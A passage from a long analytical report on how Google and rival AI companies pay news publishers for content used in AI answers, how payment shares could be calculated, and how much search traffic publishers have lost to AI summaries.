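For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. At that rate, a site with $500,000 a year in advertising revenue would get less than $500. Schwartz's headline applied the percentage to all 100 publishers, but Rijo corrected this, explaining that it describes the bottom of the range.

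Rijo adds, from the same report, that sites on niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more, and that several larger publishers have refused to join in the hope that Google will improve its offer.

Participants do not know how Google calculates the payment, which changes from month to month without explanation. "It's quite black box," one source told Davies and Guaglione, who also report that critics call the programme a legal fig leaf. An executive at a participating publisher told The Information that Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides what the content is worth. Others were more optimistic and hoped to learn which articles are valuable to Google's AI so that they could produce more of them.

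### What rival companies pay, and for what

Google's rivals have used three broad methods, sometimes in combination.

A fixed fee is the simplest method because it requires no measurement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's licence with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. Amazon's agreement with The New York Times, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its own models on Times content, including recipes and sports coverage. The Journal later put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. That is a much larger share than for the small sites in Google's pilot report, but Amazon is also buying more, and from one of the best-known newspapers in the world.

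With a fixed fee, the publisher knows what it will receive and can hire reporters on that basis. But if AI answers come to depend on its work during the contract, the fee won't rise, and without usage figures the publisher can't show at renewal that it should. Gadney raised a related complaint before the Lords committee, calling one-off payments to creators unacceptable because traditional licences usually include some share of later revenue. Some OpenAI licences are meant to address this. Adweek reported that Dotdash Meredith, the American magazine publisher now called People Inc., would get at least $16 million a year in a deal with fixed and variable parts.

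Payment per use shifts the risk of low use to the publisher. In February 2026 Microsoft launched its Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set terms and receive usage reports, and AI developers pay for what they use. Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., an early partner, had contrasted Microsoft's "a la carte" approach with the "all-you-can-eat" licence his company gave OpenAI. Microsoft did not announce a price per use.

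The calculation depends heavily on what counts as a use. One possible unit is a crawl, but a crawler may fetch an article once and the system may then use it in ten thousand answers or in none. Ceramic, an AI search company, instead pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that is helping Ceramic reach more sites, describes this in *Making AI search smarter* as payment that follows the value of the work. Google's pilot uses a third unit, contribution to the answer, which is closer to what publishers say they are owed but much harder to observe.

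Under a revenue share, a publisher's income depends partly on the AI company's success. In 2024 Perplexity, an AI search start-up, began offering publishers part of the advertising revenue from answers that drew on their work. In August 2025 it announced a $42.5 million pool for publishers and a $5-a-month subscription, Comet Plus, from which they would get 80%. That is $4 per subscriber a month, so Perplexity would need about 885,000 subscribers for a full year to generate $42.5 million for publishers. ProRata, which the FT joined in 2024, offers publishers half of its revenue and divides the money among them according to its estimates of how much each source contributed to each answer.

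Eighty per cent of a small company's subscription income may still be less money than a fraction of 1% of Google's advertising revenue. Google could probably share advertising revenue with publishers, since it already does so with video makers on YouTube. Deciding how much each publisher gets would be harder.

### Dividing a pool of money

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose Google sets aside $10,000 a month for answers about interest rates, and all those answers resemble one 200-word answer grounded in four articles. Three are general reports from a broadcaster, a national daily and a news agency, which overlap heavily and all give the new rate, the vote and the central bank's reasons. The fourth, from a small mortgage website, is the only one that explains what happens to people's monthly payments.

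Google could divide the money by the number of times the answer links to each source. Of the answer's ten links, four go to the broadcaster, three to the daily, two to the agency and one to the mortgage site. It could instead divide the money by how much of the text comes from each source. Of the 200 words, 90 come from the daily, 60 from the agency, 30 from the mortgage site and 20 from the broadcaster.

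A third way is to remove each article in turn, have the model write the answer again, and see how much worse it gets. With all four articles, the answer scores 80 out of 100 for quality. It scores 79 without the broadcaster, 78 without the daily and 77 without the agency, because in each case the other two general reports supply nearly all the same facts. Without the mortgage site it drops to 66. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 14 points, which add up to 20, so the mortgage site gets 14/20 of the money.

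This method underpays reports that overlap, though it otherwise looks like the fairest of the three. If all three general reports are removed together, the answer scores 14 because it no longer gives the rate. Together the reports were worth 66 points, but they share only $3,000 because each looks unnecessary when the other two are still available.

Economists have a standard remedy, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. An article's credit is the average amount it raises the score when the four articles are added one at a time, across every possible order. The facts common to the three general reports add 60 points, which go to whichever of the three is added first. Each report comes first among the three in a third of the orders, so it gets an average of 20 points, plus the 1, 2 or 3 points that only it can add. The mortgage site always adds 14. The credits are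 therefore 21, 22, 23 and 14, which add up to the full score of 80 (assuming that the model scores zero with no articles).

| Publisher | By citation | By share of text | By loss when removed | By Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | $4,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $2,625 |
| National daily | $3,000 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $2,750 |
| News agency | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $2,875 |
| Mortgage site | $1,000 | $1,500 | $7,000 | $1,750 |

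Each of the four publishers comes first under one of the methods. The daily ranks first by share of text but third when Google removes articles one at a time. The mortgage site gets seven times as much by removal as by citation, but falls back to last place under the Shapley value, even though removal and the Shapley value are both meant to measure contribution to quality.

The choice of method would also affect what publishers write. Payment by citation rewards whoever gets the links, and Google decides where the links go. Payment by text rewards articles that a model can easily paraphrase at length. Payment by removal rewards work that nobody else has, but none of the four methods pays for being first. If five other sites rewrite a newspaper's scoop within half an hour, removing the original barely changes the answer, so payment by removal would then give the newspaper almost nothing. The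 Shapley value would split the credit for the shared facts equally among all six.

Google has not said which of these methods it uses, if any. The phrase "contributes significantly" suggests that Google measures how much a source influences the answer. The higher earnings of anime and gaming sites would fit a rule that favours sources with few substitutes, but a simpler explanation fits equally well, that many people ask Google's AI about anime and games.

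### What a publisher would need to see

Some of these shares are easier to check than others. A publisher can count links by running searches itself, although answers vary with the wording, the user and the time of day. Microsoft's Bing Webmaster Tools already shows site owners their citations, the pages cited and the queries behind them, so Search Engine Roundtable expected something similar from Google. Even with such a report, the daily would also need the total number of links and the size of the pool to know that three links out of ten earned $3,000.

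To check a share of text, a publisher needs the answers, the passages the model received, and a rule for sentences that could have come from any of three articles. A publisher cannot check a removal score on its own, because only Google can run its system again without the page. The publisher would need the scores with and without its article, and would need to know who or what did the scoring. Checking a Shapley value would take even more information, because the value depends on the scores for every combination of articles. Four articles have 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million, so any real system would have to estimate the value from a sample, and the publisher would need to know how.

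PPC Land reported that submissions to the Lords inquiry included requests for AI developers to disclose the percentage contribution of each data source used in training. Carter told the committee that just listing the web addresses used in training would be too much, "even for Google", and compared it to summarising the internet. That objection is weaker for grounding, because Google must already keep some record of which pages contributed to which answers to calculate the payments it is making.

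Google has a legitimate reason to keep part of the formula private, because sites would tailor their articles to it, as they have long done for search rankings. Some participants already plan to adapt their articles to whatever earns money. Google also could not simply hand over its logs of readers' questions, which can be sensitive. An independent auditor could inspect the formula and the logs under confidentiality and confirm that the payments are correct. For now, participants get a monthly figure in Search Console and a record of the payments to their bank account.

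## Did more deals follow, and on what terms?

More deals followed, but the best-known became public only in October 2026, eight months after the London conference. Reach, CNN and Axios appeared as partners in the News AI pilot in the same week, and Google put the total at more than 400 publications. The prices of these three deals are not public. Information about what Google asked of publishers in the meantime comes mostly from anonymous sources.

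### A product pitch in New York

In February, the month Connal spoke in London, Google also invited American news organisations to a meeting in New York. Bloomberg's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026) reports that a product manager for applications related to the Chrome browser showed them the Summarizer API, an AI tool that summarises news articles. Google pitched it to The Washington Post, the public radio network NPR and People Inc., among others, and asked the guests to put their phones away and not record anything. Bloomberg, which spoke to three people familiar with the event, called the reception cool.

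Chrome has an interface of the same name that lets a web page use an AI model inside the browser to summarize text. A newspaper could use a tool like that to put summaries on its own site, which would at least keep its readers there. But the pitch offers software, and publishers had been asking Google for money and control, so it doesn't count towards either half of Connal's promise.

### What Google reportedly wanted in return

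In *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*, the main report on the licensing talks, Ann Gehan of The Information wrote on 25 June that Google was "tightening the screws on news publishers". Google had spent several months pitching the News AI pilot to them, and its offer included promotion in Google News and Gemini.

According to PYMNTS's summary, Gehan's unnamed source said participants in the pilot would have to give Google broad rights in exchange over how it uses their content, which could include training. The source also said Google planned to end the programme that pays publishers an annual fee to feature their articles in Google News. A publisher that stayed out of the pilot would therefore eventually lose that fee. PYMNTS did not name the older programme, but the description fits News Showcase.

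This is one person's account, and the claim about training is conditional. A contract can permit training that Google never does. A day later, MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) also listed training among the things broader permissions would allow Google to do, but the word "reportedly" in its headline suggests that it was repeating the same story. Ponsford's August reporting on the offers to British publishers is better support, though his sources were mostly unnamed too.

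Google told The Information that it had been "expanding our partnerships through our News AI pilot program" as people's news preferences changed. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the demand for training rights, and did not address the loss of the fee. In August, Google said it was still renewing Showcase agreements, which made an early closure look unlikely. The statement did not rule out a later closure, and the source in June had said only that publishers would eventually lose the fee.

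Google's request for training rights seems odd at first, because Google says it doesn't need permission to train on freely available text. Carter had ruled out paying for such training, and Google took the same position in its June policy paper.

One possible reason is that some of the text, such as archives and perhaps paywalled articles, is not freely available. Another is that some publishers have used Google-Extended to withhold their pages from Gemini training, and a licence could give Google the access this setting blocks. A licence would also remain valid if a court rejected Google's view of copyright law. Google could want that protection even if it is confident of its legal case, particularly if it costs little to add to a contract for other things.

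### How an expiring fee could lower the price

If the June source is right about the old fee, publishers had less room to refuse than the word "pilot" implies. In a hypothetical case, a newspaper receives £1 million a year from Showcase, and Google offers it £1.2 million to join the pilot, with AI rights included. The newspaper thinks those rights alone are worth £500,000.

If Showcase is going to continue, the newspaper would be selling its AI rights for an extra £200,000, and it should refuse. If Showcase is going to close anyway, the choice is between £1.2 million and nothing. The newspaper will probably sign, giving Google the rights for £200,000 more than it was already paying.

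Google could describe the same facts as replacing an old product with a new one, and argue that no company has to keep paying for app panels it no longer wants. Both descriptions may be accurate. They differ over Google's motive, which the June source's account does not settle and which makes no difference to the newspaper's budget.

The promises not to sue Google, which Ponsford understood to be in the British contracts, would also take away one way of getting a deal, and publishers would want to be paid for giving it up. Folha de S. Paulo, one of the pilot's first partners, had sued OpenAI. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reported in June that Folha had settled that case with a commercial deal.

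### Reach

On 13 October Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror, the Daily Express and many local titles, announced an agreement covering news content across its British and Irish portfolio. The agreement is part of the News AI pilot, according to *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted article based on a report in the trade magazine InPublishing.

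Hayley Cochrane, Google's director of news partnerships for the UK and Northern Europe, said the company would "pay for enhanced content rights" while testing AI features. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, said he was "pleased to work with those companies who recognise this value", referring to Reach's real-time reporting, local knowledge and archives.

North mentioned archives when describing what Reach has to offer AI companies in general, so his remark does not prove that the licence covers Reach's archive. Decades of old articles would be of little use for story previews in Google News, which summarise current ones, but more useful for training AI models or answering questions about the past.

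As Abu-Fadel noted, the announcement left out almost everything else that another publisher would want to compare:

- how much Google pays and for how long
- whether the payment depends on use
- which Reach titles the agreement covers
- which features the two companies will test
- whether the content can appear in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode

Tobitt's list of AI deals includes a usage-based agreement between Reach and Amazon. If Google now pays Reach a fixed fee, Reach could compare the two payment methods, but outsiders couldn't.

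### CNN and Axios

CNN's agreement became public two days later, on 15 October. Katz (2026) reported in *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* that CNN would be paid for expanded use of its journalism. Sicurella (2026) wrote in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* that Google could use more of the network's journalism and intellectual property.

The most informative detail in the October announcements is that CNN's deal is "multiyear". Slade had stressed in February that the FT's deal was a pilot, and one major British publisher told Ponsford that it could leave on 90 days' notice. A multiyear deal sounds less like an experiment, but CNN may have a similar exit clause, which would make the length matter less. The contract may also depart from Google's usual practice. A month earlier, Davies and Guaglione had written that Google had avoided the large lump-sum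 licences that OpenAI and others sign with major publishers. Without a figure for CNN's deal, outsiders can't tell whether that is still true.

The reports differ on whether Google's deal with CNN covers training. *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026) cites CNN as saying that Google is paying for access to content "to train AI programs and features". The Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg says the programme gives Google enhanced content rights "to develop new AI features", and doesn't mention training. Developing a feature could mean training or fine-tuning a model on CNN's articles, but it could equally mean building a news summary tool that uses the articles as input and testing whether readers like it. Keys may have had a more specific statement from CNN, or may have read "develop" as "train". The Reuters wording is the safer guide until CNN or Google says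 more.

CNN told reporters that the deal fitted its strategy of protecting its intellectual property. It was probably referring to the principle that Google should ask and pay for its material, rather than to secrecy, since the contract gives Google more of that material than it had before. Sam Felix, CNN's senior vice president of strategic partnerships and business development, expected Google's tools to help the network "explore new ways to discover and engage audiences". Reuters noted that this was CNN's first partnership since Paramount Skydance bought its parent company, Warner Bros Discovery. The agreement also suited CNN's owner, because its new chief executive, David Ellison, wants to present the combined group as a technology-driven media business.

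For Axios, an American news site, only the programme's general terms are public. Google pays publishers for enhanced content rights and says its AI features will clearly credit the source and link directly to it.

Attribution and links had been part of the offer since December 2025, but Google's account of what it pays for changed. At the launch, it said it was paying for display rights and delivery. In October, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026), it acknowledged paying for the delivery and use of content to develop new AI features. This moved Google closer to critics such as Buttle, who had faulted the launch post for leaving out payment for use. Google still hasn't said publicly that the pilot pays for answers in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

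These agreements are weak evidence for the second half of Connal's promise, the "more focused deals that help advance the user experience". A focused deal would presumably match a publisher's strength to a specific product, such as CNN's video to a video feature or the FT's market reporting to finance questions in Gemini. Google has described features for the pilot as a whole, but the FT, Reach and CNN announcements do not link the publisher's content to a specific one. Broad rights for features to be decided later are close to the opposite of a focused deal, though the contracts may contain more detail.

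### Why the FT seemed to join twice

Slade announced the FT's licence on 11 February, and five days later Tobitt counted the newspaper as a member of the programme. But Reuters included it among the publishers that joined the same programme in October, and 石井 also listed it as a new arrival.

Most likely, Google's October announcement named partners that had signed since the launch in December 2025, and reporters mistook them for that week's signings. A second contract between Google and the FT would also explain the wording, but there is no need to assume one. The total of 400 publications is therefore best read as a running count. Some had been in the pilot for months, so the figure is little help in estimating how many publishers signed in October.

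### Four hundred publications, but how many companies?

Google counts publications, and one company can own many. Reach has roughly a hundred news brands. If Google counted each one separately, a single contract would account for about a quarter of the total. Shaw Media, a family-owned Illinois group also in the pilot, publishes dozens of local titles.

The nine partners Stein and Zaidi named at the launch, the eight 石井 listed from the October announcement, and Reach make 18 names.

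| Country | Named in December 2025 | Named since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Washington Post, The Washington Examiner | Axios, CNN, Forbes, The Post and Courier, The Texas Tribune, Oil City News, Shaw Media |
| Britain | The Guardian | Financial Times, Reach (also in Ireland) |
| Germany | Der Spiegel | None |
| Spain | El País | None |
| Brazil | Folha de S. Paulo | None |
| Argentina | Infobae | None |
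| Indonesia | Kompas | None |
| India | The Times of India | None |

The number of contracts should therefore be between 18 and a little over 400. Comments by Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google news executive, suggest the lower part of that range. He told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appeared to be signing one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, and Google "a handful more". If that means about five per country, the eight countries in the table would have about 40 companies in total. The true number is probably higher, because the United States already has nine names and Google may have partners in countries it has not mentioned. But the total still seems likely to be well below 400 companies.

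All nine names added since the launch are American or British. That may reflect where Google has signed most contracts, or just which names it expected English-speaking readers to recognise. 石井 says the pilot does not operate in Japan, although the FT's owner, Nikkei, is Japanese. The table also has no publisher from France, Canada or Australia, and none from the Middle East or Africa, which are both in Connal's own region. Google has never published a full list, so it may have partners in countries that are missing from the table.

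The outlets vary more in type than in country. The FT and The Washington Post sell subscriptions to a national or international readership, while Reach's titles rely heavily on advertising. The Texas Tribune is a non-profit newsroom, and Oil City News covers Casper, Wyoming. Their inclusion partly answers the complaint that Google would deal only with famous titles, but Google may still choose whom it invites, so a small publisher may not be able to apply on its own.

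Google has kept the first half of Connal's promise, "a slightly more scaled approach", if scale is measured by the number of titles. In July 2025 Bloomberg Law's source expected the pilot to start with about 20 national outlets, and fifteen months later it had about 400 publications. But Google's older scheme, Showcase, had nearly 400 within two months of its launch and 2,800 by August 2026. At most, about one in seven Showcase titles is also in the pilot. If Google closed Showcase, as the June source expected, most of its titles would need a new contract or lose that income.

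Scale can also mean standard terms that a publisher accepts without negotiating. The separate scheme that pays about 100 publishers according to their contribution comes closer to what Connal described in that sense. A site that Google has approached joins by accepting terms in Search Console.

### After the October announcement

Schwartz still gave the October total when he wrote about Google's new help page on 8 December. He named the News AI pilot and News Showcase as sources of the licensed journalism behind the AI features in Google News.

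The mention of Showcase is surprising because Google had presented it as payment for panels, not for AI. If Showcase content also supplies the AI features, either the older contracts already allowed this or Google widened them at renewal. Either way, Google may be able to use articles from more than the 400 publications in the pilot in its AI summaries and audio briefings. The page also suggests that Showcase was still running more than five months after the source told The Information that Google planned to end it.

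Refusals and departures are harder to track than signings. A publisher that turns down a confidential offer has little reason to announce it, especially if it hopes for a better one. A partner that leaves on 90 days' notice doesn't have to tell its readers. Google's total would show a departure only if the company published it regularly and named the partners.

Publishers' accounts may eventually give some idea of how much Google pays, though not soon. The FT signed with Google in 2026, and its results for that year will not be out until 2027. Reach signed so late that its 2026 accounts cannot include even three months of payments under the new agreement. A publisher can also report the income within a wider category, such as digital revenue. Even a separate line for AI licensing could mislead if part of the money replaced a Showcase fee. In the invented example above, the newspaper would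 report £1.2 million from its AI deal but be only £200,000 better off than the year before.

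## How much search traffic have publishers lost to AI answers?

Whether a payment from Google is generous depends partly on how many readers the publisher has lost to Google's AI answers. In February 2026, Google and the publishers disagreed about whether search traffic had fallen at all. In January 2026, Press Gazette had published figures from Chartbeat, whose software counts page views on its customers' websites. Traffic from Google Search to more than 2,500 publisher sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*).

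The day after Connal's speech, Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, gave a different account at a London event hosted by the newsletter company Beehiiv. Tobitt quoted him as saying that "overall traffic referrals from search have actually not decreased" in Google's internal data. He argued that charts like Chartbeat's cover a limited number of publishers or a single market, and that some of the traffic might now be going to "emerging news sources".

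### How both accounts could be true

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google sends 100 million clicks a month to news sites, and 30 million of them go to Chartbeat's customers. If clicks to those customers fall to 20 million while clicks to all other news sites rise from 70 million to 80 million, Chartbeat's customers have lost a third of their Google search traffic, but Google's total has not changed.

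The two sides may also be counting different things. Venkataraman's "overall" could mean clicks to all websites, in which case forums and shops may have gained what newspapers lost. It could also include Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows on phones without a search. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* reports that search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, little changed since 2019. The share held steady only because the figure counts Discover as search.

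The total number of clicks Google sends to websites could also hold steady if people search more often and click less. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that 68.01% of searches ended without a click to any website in the first four months of 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024. The share of searches that produced a click therefore fell from 39.55% to 31.99%. Google would have needed about 24% more searches to send out the same number of visitors, which is possible. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote for Google that people were "searching more than ever" and that total unpaid clicks to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year".

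Google could settle the matter by publishing its records of monthly clicks to news sites, starting before AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024. The figures would need to count Search and Discover separately and include new sites, and Google would also need to name some of the emerging sources. Venkataraman gave no figures or examples in the reported remarks. The click data that Google must now give British publishers will help each one measure its own traffic, but it cannot show where the missing readers went.

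Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports Chartbeat data showing that, over two years, search traffic fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% at medium-sized sites and by 22% at those with more than 100,000. This counts against Venkataraman's explanation that readers are moving from big publishers to small ones, though not decisively. The data probably omit journalists who have just started newsletters, since they are unlikely to pay for Chartbeat. Chartbeat also does not explain whether it sorted the sites by size before or after the fall, and sorting them afterwards would put sites that had shrunk a lot into the small group.

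### A third of search traffic, but 6% of page views

The 33% fall is measured from a high point in November 2024, the month of the American presidential election. Tobitt's article also reports a fall of only 21% since May 2023. If both figures are right, search traffic rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024. Some of the later fall was probably a return to normal after the election.

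However, the decline has continued. By September 2026, Chartbeat data showed publishers' traffic from Google Search down 40% year on year (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). Ziff Davis, an American digital publisher, said its unpaid referrals from Google fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). PPC Land reported estimates by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that visits from unpaid search were down 26.7% at Forbes and 28.9% at CNN in July 2026. Forbes and CNN are now partners in the News AI pilot.

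Total page views have fallen much less than search traffic. In Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), average weekly page views across the network fell 5.89%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which the company considers normal after a year full of elections. More page views now come from readers clicking through to another page on the same site, and from links in emails and messaging apps. Chatbots have replaced little of the loss. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of the total.

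None of this shows how much of the search loss is due to AI. Chartbeat records where a site's readers came from, so it can't count people who read an AI Overview and stayed on Google. Other things were changing too. Google changed its ranking system in August 2024, and *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that direct visits to news publishers, from people who go to a site without a search engine, kept declining after May 2024 alongside visits from search. AI summaries in Google's results don't obviously explain the decline in direct visits.

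### What happens when a summary appears

To isolate the effect of AI answers, researchers have to compare searches with and without them.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how AI answers affect search traffic. Pew, an American polling and research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 Google searches. It reran each search in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, and 18% did. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

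News reports often describe this as clicks falling by half. If clicks inside the summary are included, the comparison is 9% with a summary against 15% without, a gap of 40%. The summaries did not necessarily cause this gap, because the two groups of searches were different. Pew found summaries on 60% of searches that began with a question word and on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants to go to its website and will click the link to it regardless of what else is on the page. Some people may also have seen a different page in March from the one Pew retrieved in April. Google has disputed the study.

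An experiment avoids the first problem by randomly choosing who sees the summaries. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For 396 of them, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

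Over two weeks, these two groups made 70,132 searches. On searches where Google produced an AI Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, and people whose extension had hidden it made 0.61. AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% when they appeared. On searches without an AI Overview, the groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the figure to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket, a site on competition policy.

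Hiding the summaries did not measurably change how often people searched. This counts against Google's argument that AI Overviews make up for lost clicks by encouraging more searches, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of a tenth or more. Visitors who clicked through when AI Overviews were present left again just as often as other visitors and stayed no longer, which does not support the claim of "higher quality clicks" in Reid's title.

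Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, and clicks barely changed when Google placed one lower down. Links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. Adding more of those links, as Connal said Google was doing, may therefore matter less to publishers than where Google puts the summary.

The remaining 295 participants had all their searches sent to AI Mode. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the ordinary group. Many dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is only weak evidence of what would happen if AI Mode replaced the normal results page.

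The experiment covers paid volunteers on desktop computers, while many people read news on phones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, instead studied the actual launch of AI Overviews, which Google introduced in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. The economists compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, before and after the launch. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French.

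These percentages look small partly because only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If the entire loss fell on American readers, it would be roughly 13% of their search visits. That estimate is probably too high, since Google extended AI Overviews to other countries before the study period ended. Some articles still cite the study for a fall of about 15% across English Wikipedia, but its October 2026 version gives the lower figures. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals.

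### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

The figure in a headline about AI and web traffic may be the share of searches that show an AI answer, the drop in clicks when one appears, or the drop in a website's total visits. These figures can differ tenfold for the same site.

The share of searches that show an AI Overview depends heavily on which searches the researchers choose. It was 18% in Pew's data and 42% in Agarwal and Sen's. A few weeks later, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) and got an AI Overview for 13.7%. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, which implies that fewer than one in ten of the trending searches was a question. Google also says it holds back AI Overviews on rapidly evolving topics. A search for "interest rate decision" at noon may therefore return only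 links, while a question that evening about what the decision means for the searcher's mortgage will probably get an AI answer.

Agarwal and Sen's numbers show how the first two percentages combine. Out of 1,000 searches, 420 show an AI Overview. At 0.38 clicks each, those searches produce about 160 clicks, where they would have produced 256 without the summaries. The other 580 searches produce about 365 clicks either way. The total is 525 clicks instead of 621, so a 38% fall on the affected searches is a fall of about 16% across all of them. (Comparing the two groups directly over all searches gives 19%, but some of that gap comes from searches that had no AI Overview to hide.)

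The effect on a publisher's total traffic depends on the share of its visits that come from Google Search. A 16% loss of search visits reduces total visits by 4% if that share is a quarter, and by about 11% if it is 70%.

The 16% figure is also evidence that AI Overviews do not explain all of the 33% fall Chartbeat measured. It compares the present with having no AI Overviews at all, but Americans were already seeing them in November 2024, when Chartbeat's year began. Some publishers will have lost more than the average because their articles answer questions an AI can answer in a paragraph. People may also click less as they get used to the summaries, a change that a two-week experiment cannot detect. But part of the fall probably has other causes, such as the quieter news year, changes in ranking, and readers asking a chatbot instead of Google.

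### Will Google traffic to British publishers halve by 2027?

In July 2026 Press Gazette published a forecast headlined *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve by Q3 2027* (Reeves, 2026). Richard Reeves speaks for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), the trade body that commissioned the study behind the forecast. David Buttle, who had earlier compared Google's AI deals to Showcase, wrote the study.

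Buttle analysed 10.8 billion page views over six months from eight large British publishing groups. Visits from unpaid Google results fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The forecast assumes that these visits keep falling by the same percentage every quarter. They would be at 52% of their original level after nine falls and 48% after ten, in the third quarter of 2027.

The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast depends on a single change between two quarters, and some of that change was seasonal. Over the same three months, visits from Google rose by 37% for sport and 22% for travel, but these increases provide little evidence about AI's effect. The data were also a year old when the forecast appeared.

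Even so, the result is not extreme, because a fall of 7.1% a quarter is about 25% a year, less than the 33% and 40% that Chartbeat recorded. At 33% a year, the British groups' traffic would halve in about 21 months, before the end of 2026. Media executives expected a slower decline. In the Reuters Institute survey that Tobitt reported in January, 280 of them predicted an average fall of 43% over three years.

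In the AOP study, the differences between publishers matter more than the averages. News publishers lost about 5% in the quarter, while consumer and business titles lost 18%. Traffic to how-to guides fell by more than 20%, but traffic to opinion pieces rose 4%. Reeves reported in *AOP CRUNCH* that the study also included a test by the polling firm Ipsos, which found that AI Overviews cut clicks by 18%. That is about half the effect in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The test may have relied on what people said they would do, since 34% of respondents said they would click a link in an AI Overview, compared with 41% for a normal search.

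### What fee would replace the loss?

A publisher can estimate the yearly fee that would make up for its lost search visits by multiplying its monthly search visits by the share lost, the revenue per visit, and twelve.

A hypothetical newspaper funded by advertising used to get 10 million visits a month from Google Search and has lost 30% of them. If it earns $20 per thousand visits, losing those 3 million visits costs it $60,000 a month, and it would need $720,000 a year to replace that revenue. The $20 is plausible, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that display advertising earns between $8.99 and $30.81 per thousand page views.

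A hypothetical subscription newspaper gets only 2 million search visits a month and has also lost 30% of its search traffic. It earns the same $20 per thousand visits from advertising, but one search visitor in 2,000 eventually subscribes, and each subscriber is worth $400 over the years they stay. Subscriptions therefore add $200 per thousand visits.

| Invented newspaper | Search visits a month, before | Visits lost a month | Revenue per 1,000 visits | Yearly fee to replace the loss |
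|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising-funded | 10 million | 3 million | $20 | $720,000 |
| Subscription | 2 million | 600,000 | $220 | $1,584,000 |

The subscription title needs a fee more than twice as large, even though it lost only a fifth as many visits. The estimate of its fee is also much less certain because it depends on how many visitors subscribe. If one in 20,000 subscribes instead of one in 2,000, the fee drops to $288,000.

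The FT resembles the second newspaper. Its paying readers can go straight to its site or app, so falling search traffic does little immediate damage. The damage comes later, when people who never discover the FT don't subscribe. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that AI Overviews mainly remove the less interested visitors, though someone satisfied by a three-sentence summary was perhaps never going to buy a subscription. They also argue that a licence fee may replace advertising income but not the direct relationship with a reader, or what a publisher learns from it.

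When an advertising-funded publisher such as Reach loses search traffic, it loses revenue in the same month. That loss is easier to price, and a cash payment comes closer to replacing it.

Google and a publisher would argue most about the share of search traffic lost to AI answers. If the first newspaper counts only a 16% loss from AI Overviews, its fee falls from $720,000 to $384,000. According to Venkataraman, some of the missing readers have gone to another news site, and Google would not normally compensate a newspaper for that.

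Buying the visits back would cost far more than either figure. PPC Land reported that the hundred largest media publishers spent an estimated $113 million on search advertising in July 2026 and got 23.7 million visits, or about $4.77 each, while the first newspaper earns two cents from a visit. Publishers can afford such prices only for unusually profitable searches, such as those by people about to buy something, so the ad price is a poor guide to what an ordinary lost reader is worth.

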